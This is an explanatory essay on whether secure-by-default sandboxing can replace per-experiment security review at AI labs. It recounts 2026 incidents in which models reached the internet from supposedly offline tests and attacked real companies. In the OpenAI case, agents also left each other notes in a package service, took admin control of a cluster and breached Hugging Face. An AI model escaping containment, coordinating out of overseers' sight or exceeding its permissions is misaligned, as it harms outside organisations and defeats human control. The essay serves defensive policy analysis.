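# Security review of AI experiments and whether secure defaults can replace it

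## Security reviews, secure defaults and what counts as an AI experiment

AI companies and government testing institutes regularly run experiments in which language models write and run code, browse the web or attack practice targets. Many of these models are not yet public, and in some experiments the testers deliberately switch off the model's safeguards. An organisation can review the security of each experiment before it starts. It can also build its computing infrastructure so that ordinary experiments are safe without a review. People disagree about whether good enough infrastructure makes the reviews unnecessary.

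Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know how well an unreleased model can break into computers, and plans to run it a few hundred times against each of several practice targets. At one company, she tells the security team which model she will use, which safeguards are off and what the model needs to access, then waits for an answer. At another, she submits a configuration file to a shared platform, and the runs begin without anyone reviewing her plan. The machines that execute the model's commands still have no internet connection, because the platform doesn't give any machine one unless somebody asks for it.

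One platform of the latter kind is Hawk, whose documentation is published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, every test on Hawk starts offline, and a researcher who needs the internet adds a line of configuration to allow either full access or access to particular hosts. At "strict", the tighter of Hawk's two levels, the test itself (the package of instructions, files and grading code, often written by someone else) cannot enable access. If it requests a connection and the researcher has allowed none, the run stops with an error before the model has done anything.

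### The basic terms

An AI experiment is any training run, evaluation or research run in which a lab or tester lets a model produce or execute actions, before or apart from its public release. The hacking test is an experiment. A reinforcement learning run, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts, is also one, though the people running it may not think of it that way. A shop's customer-service agent built on a released model is not. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, makes a similar distinction. It covers tests of cyber ability in which models have code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced the safeguards, and it excludes production systems.

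A harder case involves Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which runs without the usual safeguards against hacking and is available to some of the company's partners. A partner that uses it to find security holes in its own network has a model in a risky state, but this is not an AI experiment because the partner is using the model rather than testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions separate practices, still in development, for these partners.

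A model produces text that requests a command, and a separate program runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and the actions inside them can be as routine as editing a PowerPoint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the same separation in Inspect, its open-source testing framework. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests.

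AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model has, the host machine it might break out onto, and the network it can reach. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. An ordinary container, the most common kind of sandbox, shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with everything else on its machine, so a model that took over the kernel would control the whole machine even if the container had no internet access. Hardened sandboxes add another barrier, such as a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A prompt telling the model it is in a simulation is not a sandbox, because it doesn't isolate the model from anything.

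Outbound access is the ability of a program inside the sandbox to reach other networks, including the internet. For example, a command that downloads a software package from a public repository needs it. On Hawk or Inspect, the request to the model does not count as outbound access, because a program outside the sandbox sends it. Some AI companies offer a search tool that runs on their own servers, so a model can search the web while its sandbox is offline. This is not strictly outbound access, but METR advises researchers to treat switching such a tool on as granting network access.

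A secure default is a protection that applies to every experiment unless someone deliberately removes it. The idea is old in software security. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on the subject, describes its original form as a rule that a system should start from no access and identify the conditions under which it permits some. In later literature, the idea also covers starting with risky functions off and protective functions on. Hawk's lack of an internet connection is a secure default. Its strict level is a secure default only where the people who run the installation have set it for everyone. Elsewhere, a researcher who doesn't choose a level gets the looser "standard" level, and has to remember to select strict if she wants it.

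An exception is permission for one experiment to run without a protection that the default would impose. For example, Hawk's hardened sandboxes cannot give the programs inside them access to a graphics processor, so a test that needs one will not start at the strict level. The researcher can lift the restriction, but the part of the sandbox with the processor then runs as an ordinary container, without its own barrier around the kernel. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR recommends replacing the lost protection with another, called a compensating control, by keeping the internet off, monitoring more closely, having a person approve actions, or using dedicated machines.

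An exception differs from a misconfiguration in that someone has permitted it. A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from what the people responsible believe it to be. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models reached real systems from another company's test environment because someone had left the internet connection open by mistake. This was a misconfiguration because nobody had decided to do without the protection.

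A security review is a decision by a person or committee, before an experiment starts, on whether it may run and under what conditions. AISI has in mind case-by-case decisions between technical leads and the senior people responsible for a risk. Some other checks are similar but don't meet this definition. Hawk rejects faulty configurations without a person making the decision. METR suggests having a human approve a model's commands one at a time in high-risk runs, but the experiment has already started by then. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic usually ran automated checks on a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had taken place.

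University rules can be less relevant to reviewing AI experiments than they look. Caltech's *LLM Services Security Governance Standard* requires a risk assessment before production use and gives research pilots in sandbox accounts an easier path. The assessment happens in advance, but it covers a product rather than an experiment, and the standard treats research as less dangerous. At a company testing an unreleased model for hacking ability, research may well be the more dangerous activity.

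An exception to a secure default does not have to involve a review. On Hawk, the researcher herself adds the line that allows internet access. This step is deliberate and recorded in the configuration, but Hawk does not require a second person to approve it.

### Rules, defaults and enforced boundaries

The statement "our experiments have no internet access" can mean three quite different things.

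A secure default can be a rule that people must follow. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including a hardened sandbox with no internet. Anthropic introduces the sandbox with the words "by default", but for an outside tester it is a rule, and a tester who forgets it gets whatever internet connection the machine has.

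It can be a default, which settles what happens if nobody acts. A tester on Hawk who forgets about the network gets no internet.

A secure default can also be an enforced boundary, a limit that the infrastructure imposes whatever the experimenter or the model does. On Hawk, all the sandboxes run on a group of machines called the cluster. Even if a researcher gives her sandbox access to the entire internet, it still can't reach anything else inside the cluster, including other people's sandboxes and the cluster's control interface.

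The same limit can be a default for one person and a boundary for another. At Hawk's strict level, the internet block is a default for the researcher, who can lift it, but a boundary for the test's author and the model, who cannot. Calling a limit "enforced" therefore makes little sense without specifying whom it is enforced against. A platform's operators can usually change anything on it. Enforcement also depends on software that may have flaws. In July 2026, models at OpenAI got out of a sealed sandbox through a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could have fixed it.

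Instructions in a prompt are also rules, but for the model. Anthropic asks testers to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A claim can turn out to be false, as one did in July, and Anthropic thinks this may have led its models to doubt that the systems they saw were real. A clear instruction probably helps, but it works only if the model complies, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

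### Reviewing an experiment and reviewing the platform

"Security review" is also ambiguous. It can mean a review of the hacking test, with its particular model, targets and permissions, or a review of the platform that runs that test and all the others.

In the summer of 2026, after its models had escaped, OpenAI both reviewed experiments and worked to secure the platform they ran on. It paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to determine which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Over the following weeks, it also set stricter isolation requirements, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and invested in using its own models to attack the platform's boundaries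 continuously. Anthropic also did both. It kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until people had reviewed them, and it had unreleased models try to escape the software that runs its sandboxes.

Reviews of the platform and reviews of individual experiments find different problems. A flaw in the virtual machines affects every experiment, but a person reading one research plan would be unlikely to notice it. One of Anthropic's July incidents involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. A platform review would not have found this, because the problem was in the test. Platform reviews also need repeating less often, since an improvement protects every later run until the platform changes, while each new experiment needs its own decision.

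Some checks fall between security review and secure defaults. In spring 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and required every repaired task to pass a new certification before further training. This was mostly quality control, though Anthropic suspects that such defects contribute to dangerous behaviour later. Like a review, it examined the content of experiments, but it was not repeated for each experiment, since a task can be used in many training runs. Anthropic also wants testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. That check happens once per experiment, but a script could do it, and it doesn't determine whether the experiment should run at all.

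The dispute is about whether individual experiments need a security review. Someone has to examine the platform either way, because its secure defaults offer no protection if they don't work.

### What review is meant to prevent

The first threat is theft of the model. A model's weights are its learnable parameters, which "encode the core capabilities" of the model, according to the research organisation RAND. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without its developer's safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data.

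Data can leak without any theft of weights. AISI notes that many of its evaluations require the model to use services outside the institute's control, such as code repositories and third-party tools. The model may include sensitive information in its requests, either because hostile text on a web page tricks it into doing so (a "prompt injection") or because its own reasoning leads it to.

Finally, a model can act on systems that belong to other people. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it worried mainly that models would damage infrastructure by accident. In 2026, models attacked real organisations during tests, which made the threat to outside systems much more prominent. Anthropic now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems among the risks it must defend against.

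Blocking outbound access helps with all three, though not equally. An offline sandbox makes it hard for a model to attack a stranger's server, but it does little about the risk from an employee whose account can already read the weights.

### Why experiments differ from products

A released product comes with protections that an experiment may lack. Anthropic's public models run with classifiers, programs that read the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers of hacking ability often get the model with these safeguards reduced, because they learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. AISI likewise tests under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and the open internet available. AISI provided internet access to mirror the tools a real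 attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which also describes the tighter controls AISI has since introduced.

An unreleased model's abilities are also partly unknown, and the purpose of an experiment is often to discover them. OpenAI determined only on August 7, 2026, while its Astra model was still in development, that the model might have a critical level of hacking ability. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Any earlier experiment with Astra ran under conditions chosen for a model believed to be less dangerous. AISI adds that testers find it hard to predict which tools a model will need during a long task, how skilled it will be, and whether it will pursue goals of its own.

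Hacking tests also reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, as Anthropic points out, and testers run them many thousands of times. If a model leaves its assigned targets in one run out of 1,000, and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 runs is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The protections around a product do not automatically carry over to experiments, though it isn't obvious that experiments are riskier overall, because products have many more users and some are malicious.

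Official documents have begun to reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include risks of severe harm from developing and storing its most advanced models, as well as from using or deploying them. For example, a model could materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

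### The two positions

People who would rely on secure defaults argue that if every experiment starts in a closed sandbox and the platform enforces the limits that matter, approving experiments one by one adds delay but little safety. They say security staff should work on improving the platform instead, because each improvement protects every run.

Supporters of keeping security review argue that some legitimate experiments will always need something the default forbids, such as open internet access, a weaker sandbox or a model without its safeguards. Someone must then decide whether each such experiment is worth the risk and what should replace the missing protection.

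## The argument that secure defaults make review unnecessary

The argument for dropping security review altogether needs four premises:

1. A platform's designers can state the properties that matter without knowing what any particular experiment is for.
2. The platform can enforce those properties.
3. Every experiment runs on the platform.
4. The enforcement keeps working as models become more capable.

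Suppose a lab decides that only two properties matter: no program in a sandbox can reach the internet, and none can read a model's weights. If the platform enforces both on every run, no experiment can do harm, so a review takes up the researcher's time without making anything safer, whether the reviewer approves the experiment or rejects it. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep reviews has to reject at least one premise.

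Even if a premise of this argument is false, review helps only if the reviewer can do something about the resulting problem. A reviewer reading a research plan won't find an unknown flaw in the virtual machines that lets a model escape. At most, she can decide that the experiment is too dangerous to run on those machines. Review is more clearly useful if the harm depends on an experiment's purpose, or if some experiments can't run on the platform, because a research plan would normally reveal both.

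In a more modest version of the argument, secure defaults make review unnecessary for most experiments, and the premises need to hold only for those experiments. The software companies that inspired the argument have mostly ended up with something like this version.

### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed eight principles for protecting data on computers that several people share. One of them is fail-safe defaults, which means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The paper credits this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

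Their first reason is that designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things they need to protect, and it is safer if access to those is denied by default. The second is that if a rule meant to grant access is wrong, a legitimate user can't get in and soon complains, but if a rule meant to block access is wrong, everything appears to work and the error may go unnoticed. Similarly, a researcher whose offline sandbox can't download a package will probably find out within minutes, but one whose sandbox has an unwanted internet connection may never find out.

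Das Chowdhury, Tahaei and Rashid (2022), in *Better Call Saltzer & Schroeder*, apply the principle to the attack on SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software manages computer networks. Attackers hid malicious code in an Orion update, which many government agencies and companies installed. The code lay dormant and then contacted the attackers' server, disguising its messages as ordinary Orion traffic. Das Chowdhury and colleagues argue that fail-safe defaults would have blocked outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. They make this judgement in hindsight, without a test, but it shows why the idea appeals to people who run AI experiments. The default would not have required customers to know that the update was malicious.

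Saltzer and Schroeder were more cautious about their principles than the four-premise argument is. They call them warnings rather than absolute rules, and they say that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, so that someone has an opportunity to judge whether they need it. A prescript is close to a security review, so the paper includes both fail-safe defaults and human judgement about access, and it doesn't present one as a replacement for the other.

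### The paved road

Netflix organised its security team around secure defaults. Its "paved road" is a set of libraries, tools and self-service applications that make developers both more productive and more secure, according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter. For example, a developer who needs a login page can use a standard library that the security team has already hardened, or do more work to build her own. Netflix describes this as building guardrails rather than gates that would limit speed.

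The newsletter credits the term to Jason Chan, who ran security at Netflix for many years, in an editor's note to Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering*. Chan said on a podcast from Snyk, a software security company, that as head of security he wanted to make as few decisions as possible. Netflix generally tries to spread decisions across the company, and he thought the security team should give people the context to make their own.

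In a post quoted in Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On*, Netflix reports that a team could go from an empty project to a working internet application with secure logins in a little under ten minutes. Automating the setup and streamlining the security review saved developers days, if not weeks, on each application. However, the ten-minute figure is for a typical application "with no unusual security complications", and Netflix streamlined the review rather than abolishing it.

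The paved road also allows exceptions. tl;dr sec's *The Race to Make a Business of Secure Defaults* describes the idea as 95% of people staying on the road and the rest leaving only for exceptional reasons. The 95% is an aspiration rather than a measurement, but if it held for AI experiments, one in 20 would still need some other arrangement.

### How Google made some flaws rare

Google has gone furthest in showing that a default can eliminate a whole class of mistakes. In *Secure by Design at Google*, Kern (2024) recommends starting from invariants, properties a system should keep "no matter what", even if a user makes a bad choice or someone attacks it. One of his examples is that all traffic across untrusted networks uses an approved secure protocol. An equivalent for AI experiments might be that sandboxed programs can connect only to hosts on an approved list.

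Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues that guidance and review can't guarantee a security property, because developers sometimes forget the guidance and reviewers miss bugs in large projects. If each part of a web service has to check who is making a request, one forgotten check breaks the property, and a reviewer must read every part again at each release. If a shared framework checks every request before it gets through, the reviewer only has to read the framework.

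*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how this works for SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author. The program builds a command in the database language SQL by joining three pieces of text: `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '`, whatever the reader typed, and a closing quotation mark. A reader who types `' OR '1'='1` adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every book. On a site that stores medical records, the same trick could expose all of them. The database can't prevent this because it receives the command as a single piece of text, with nothing to mark which part came from the programmer.

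Google's solution has several steps:

1. The programmer writes the query with a question mark where the reader's text belongs and sends that text separately. The database then treats it as a value to look up and never as part of the command.
2. To make sure programmers do this, Google's database library defines a special type of text called `TrustedSqlString`. Only a few functions can create it, and they accept only text that a programmer wrote into the source code. Programmers can join several such pieces together.
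3. The library's query function accepts a `TrustedSqlString` and nothing else. If a programmer tries to insert the reader's text directly, the program won't compile.
4. An automatic check rejects code that avoids the library and calls the database directly.

The programmer doesn't have to remember a rule or ask anyone for approval. Experts need to examine the library carefully, but not the queries in hundreds of applications. Hawk's strict level treats a test's request for internet access similarly.

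The automatic check matters because the guarantee covers only code that goes through it. Google can require the check before code is added to its shared repository. A lab can't enforce an equivalent check on every experiment if its researchers can also rent a cloud machine and run a model there, however good its main platform is.

Google still makes exceptions because some code, including the safe library itself, has to call the database directly. Before a programmer can add such code, a team of experts must put the module on a central list, which gives them a chance to review it. Kern says this is sustainable only if developers almost never need an exception, so Google has to supply safe tools for nearly everything they want to do. Google's method therefore still relies on review, but concentrates it on the small amount of code that needs something the default forbids.

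### Google's measured results

According to Kern, by November 2025 the hundreds of applications using these database tools had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw. Google used similar methods against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in another user's browser. Over several years, hundreds of complex web applications together averaged less than one report of such a flaw per year. Google Photos, which used the safe frameworks from the start, had never had one.

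Google has also published figures on memory safety. In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers often exploit this. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes by refusing to compile the code or by checking it as it runs. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Kern reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and the share dropped below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't shrink simply because other flaws became more common.

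Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code was closer to 1,000 per million. One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but even the upper end of a standard 95% interval, about 1.1 flaws per million lines, is roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

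Using Rust, a safer language than C++, didn't slow Android's developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This helps the case for secure defaults, since people often assume that security slows development. However, these are Google's own figures, and although they compare changes of similar size, other differences between the projects could explain part of the gap.

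About 4% of Android's Rust code is inside blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler would otherwise forbid. An operating system has to control hardware directly, so Vander Stoep says that simply banning unsafe code "is not workable". According to Google's data, a line in these blocks is still much less likely to contain a bug than a line of C or C++, and he suggests that the extra scrutiny the blocks receive may be one reason. However, another default stopped the one potential flaw from being exploitable. Android's memory allocator surrounds some areas of memory with guard pages, which turned the error into a visible crash, and Google fixed it before any public release.

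### Why reviewing every experiment is hard to sustain

Even a good reviewer has limited time. A lab that runs 1,000 experiments a week and spends two hours reviewing each one needs 2,000 hours of review a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each. If secure defaults are enough for 98% of the experiments, only 20 need review, which one person can do in 40 hours.

More generally, if a lab runs $N$ experiments a week, the defaults cover a fraction $c$ of them, and each remaining review takes $h$ hours, the weekly load is $N(1-c)h$ hours. With two-hour reviews, this gives:

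| Share covered by defaults | Reviewers for 1,000 experiments a week | Reviewers for 10,000 experiments a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 5 | 50 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 98% | 1 | 10 |

These numbers are invented, and they probably understate the review still needed with secure defaults, because the experiments that don't fit the defaults are likely to be the complicated ones. If each takes ten hours to review rather than two, the lab with 98% coverage needs five reviewers instead of one. The example may also overstate the work of reviewing everything, since a lab could approve similar experiments in a batch. Even with both corrections, a lab that reviews everything has to hire reviewers as fast as it adds experiments, while improving a default reduces the review load in every later week. The example doesn't show that the last 20 experiments can go without review.

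Netflix had a similar experience with software permissions. Developers had an incentive to release features quickly, so they often gave their programs far more access than needed. The usual remedy was for security staff to review and write the permissions by hand. In 2018, the Netflix engineer Travis McPeak argued that this becomes impractical as software grows more complex and changes faster. He wrote that a central gatekeeper "doesn't scale efficiently" and is likely to slow everyone down.

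Defenders of secure defaults also say that reviewers get tired. Somebody who has approved 200 harmless experiments may well read the next plan less carefully. This is plausible, but Kern, writing about Google, reports only that reviewers miss bugs in large projects and does not attribute this to fatigue. How often reviewers of AI experiments miss something would have to be measured separately.

Delay can also discourage people from asking for review. A researcher with a deadline might describe a new experiment as a small change to an approved one, or run it on a machine the reviewers don't know about. The review process then makes the lab less safe, because it has led researchers to hide what they are doing. But a strict default can have the same effect. Ruohonen cites research in which developers disabled security measures that got in their way, introducing vulnerabilities and even breaking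 encryption. To avoid this, tl;dr sec recommends allowing some variation within the paved road, so that people have less reason to leave it.

The best practical argument may be that a default protects people who never thought to ask. A review process works only if someone realises that her project needs a review. A researcher starting a routine reinforcement learning run may not think of it as an experiment, but she is still protected if the platform keeps the sandbox offline. In one study that Ruohonen cites, participants were happy to use two-factor authentication when it was part of registration but would not have set it up later.

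### What research on secure defaults has found

Much of this reasoning assumes that people usually leave defaults alone. tl;dr sec offers several explanations: changing a setting takes effort, and people fear losing what they have, put the change off, and assume an expert chose the default for good reasons. Ruohonen's review found similar claims throughout the literature. In one of the studies, 83.2% of students had not changed their passwords, but another study found that people frequently altered the default settings of wireless networks.

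Ruohonen concludes that empirical research has mostly been absent, apart from a few surveys and experiments. The literature offers little robust evidence for its claims about human behaviour, and Ruohonen more or less classes many of them as "folklore". The papers also contain nothing about how secure defaults work in organisations. This gap is important because whether a lab can safely abolish its review committee depends on how the organisation works. Google's results partly fill the gap for coding flaws, but they don't show what would happen if Google stopped reviewing exceptions to its defaults.

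The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Ruohonen worked alone and searched only two databases. Both cover computing research, so studies from the social sciences would mostly be missing.

The review also identified four recurring problems with secure defaults:

- In an emergency, people may need to get around them. Hospital staff sometimes have to bypass access controls to save a patient's life.
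- Designers can't foresee every use. One of the papers questions whether anyone can design a default in advance that anticipates them all, and warns that "today's secure default becomes tomorrow's vulnerability".
- Developers invent workarounds, which can be more dangerous than the behaviour the default was supposed to prevent.
- Security can come at the expense of other things, such as performance.

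The difficulty of foreseeing uses seems the most serious of these problems for AI experiments, because researchers often run them to find out what a new model can do. It is a reason not to assume that today's enforcement will still work on next year's model. Ruohonen still thinks abandoning secure defaults because of unintended consequences would be counterproductive, and none of the problems justifies starting experiments with internet access enabled.

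### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A coding flaw is easier to define in advance than a dangerous experiment. In Kern's account, a risky operation has a precondition that must be true immediately before it runs. If a program asks for the tenth item in a list, the list must have at least ten items. The flaws that Google has nearly eliminated have the same definition in every program, whether it is a game or a banking system. Purpose can still matter in software security. For example, tl;dr sec points out that companies serving the US government may need a particular encryption standard that, for everyone else, is less secure than the alternatives.

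Two training runs could take place in identical offline sandboxes, one rewarding a model for repairing security holes and the other rewarding it for hiding its actions from a monitor so that researchers can study deception. The platform might record the same model, network settings and hardware for both. But the second run produces a model that could be much more dangerous if someone later used it for ordinary work, and a person would have to look at the task or its grader to know this.

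Defenders of secure defaults can reply that containing a program doesn't require knowing its purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a register that records where a program's area of memory begins and how long it is. The hardware checks every attempt to use memory against those limits, and the check is the same whether the program is calculating salaries or trying to steal them. Likewise, if nothing can leave the sandbox, containment works the same way whether the model inside is repairing software or practising deception. The lab can also apply one rule to the results of both runs, such as keeping all newly trained weights on the platform.

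This reply works well for the model's actions during the run. It is less convincing about the results, because researchers run experiments to get something out of them, such as a score, a transcript, a working attack or a new model. The platform can hold all of these back by default, but then someone has to decide what to release, and that decision may well depend on what the experiment was for. Strictly speaking, that decision is not a security review, since it happens after the experiment, so a defender could accept it and still oppose reviewing experiments before they start.

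Rare failures may also matter more when a default protects a model's weights. Less than one report a year across hundreds of applications is an excellent result for cross-site scripting, because a company can usually fix the flaw. But one failure of an equally reliable default could let a thief copy the weights, and fixing the flaw afterwards would not get them back.

Finally, Google's method assumes that programmers are trying to cooperate. Kern describes how a programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` by writing each letter of the alphabet into the source code as a separate piece of trusted text, then using those pieces to spell out whatever an attacker typed. The program would still compile, but without the protection. Google doesn't worry much about this because the trick is so obviously inappropriate that its developers are very unlikely to use it. In an AI experiment, however, the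 model writes much of the code, and hacking tests reward it for finding ways around obstacles. Kern says safe coding is not meant for places where programmers may be malicious, such as a cloud service that runs its customers' programs. AI experiments are more like that kind of service than like Google's own codebase, and the service's safety depends on how well its sandboxes contain the programs it runs.

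## Whether the default isolation holds

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their models had reached the internet from tests that should have been offline, and had then broken into other organisations' systems. The argument for secure defaults depends on a platform being able to enforce isolation, and on that enforcement continuing to work as models become more capable. The two cases test these premises. AISI also had an incident that summer, but its testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

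Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's models broke through a real boundary. A check that would have caught the open connection would probably have missed the second problem.

### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, all in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

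Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole credentials from it and used them to gain further access. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and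 broke into one company's application, partly through SQL injection. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious. That brings the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody noticed the first intrusion for at least six months.

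Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic searched every run that it thought might have had an internet connection, but many may have had none, so this rate isn't the chance that a model with an accidental connection will attack someone.

This was a silent error of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. The open connection broke nothing, so neither company had a reason to investigate. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three incidents within two days.

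The models' restraint was not a reliable substitute for isolation. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the prompt. By September, it thought instead that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clues that the environment was real changed its actions little unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own usually continued the attack in reruns. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, but even 30% is far too high to leave the connection open and trust the model.

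### What a review would have caught

A reviewer who read the proposal for one of these tests would have had little reason to object, because it would have said that the test had no internet access, as both companies believed. Reading 100 similar proposals wouldn't have helped, since all of them would have contained the same false statement.

A technician could have found the problem in minutes by trying to open an outside web page from the affected machines. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, so one good check of those environments might have prevented them all. That check would have had to cover every machine the model could use, because a sandbox can be cut off from the internet while another machine in the same exercise is online. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

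A reviewer who read the test materials closely could still have helped by noticing the name clash with a real company, or that the prompt didn't limit where the model could search. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But the internet connection would still have been open for the next test. The reviewer could also have asked Irregular to show that the machines were offline, but that would have been a review of the platform rather than the experiment.

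This case does little to weaken the premise that a platform can enforce isolation. Blocking the connection was technically easy, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The case does more to weaken the premise that every experiment runs on the platform. In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those in other companies' environments.

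Anthropic's own sandboxes did better, but they also had misconfigurations, so the problem is not limited to work with contractors. When Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

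### A breakable boundary at OpenAI

OpenAI ran many training tasks and evaluations in containers without direct internet access. Models often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers use Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted on its research network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet and pass them on. All the models could therefore send requests to a program with internet access, although they never had to contact an outside repository themselves.

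The trouble began in ordinary training rather than in a hacking test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent (a model working with tools over many steps) that had to complete a spreadsheet on May 8 using linked files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Over the next two months, agents turned Artifactory into a message board and then a way onto the internet:

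| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in separate runs begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. |
| June 26 | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator rights over Artifactory. |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity crashes Artifactory. OpenAI discovers the intrusion, rebuilds the service and blocks the route to administrator rights. |
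| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 10–13 | Agents find leaked credentials, combine them with further flaws and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. After a security alert, OpenAI begins stopping the runs. |
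| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and discloses the incident. |

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation they were working on. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its databases and internal messaging. At OpenAI, they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Staff had seen some of the warning signs in May and June but did not stop the runs.

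Some of OpenAI's protections worked. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a package service. OpenAI had put one barrier around the container and another around the network, but both allowed traffic to Artifactory, so an agent that could misuse it didn't have to defeat the network controls separately.

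A reviewer reading the plan for ExploitGym in June would have read that the containers had no direct internet access, which was true. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), but even testing had not revealed the zero-days. The reviewer would also have been unlikely to look at the spreadsheet task, which didn't involve hacking.

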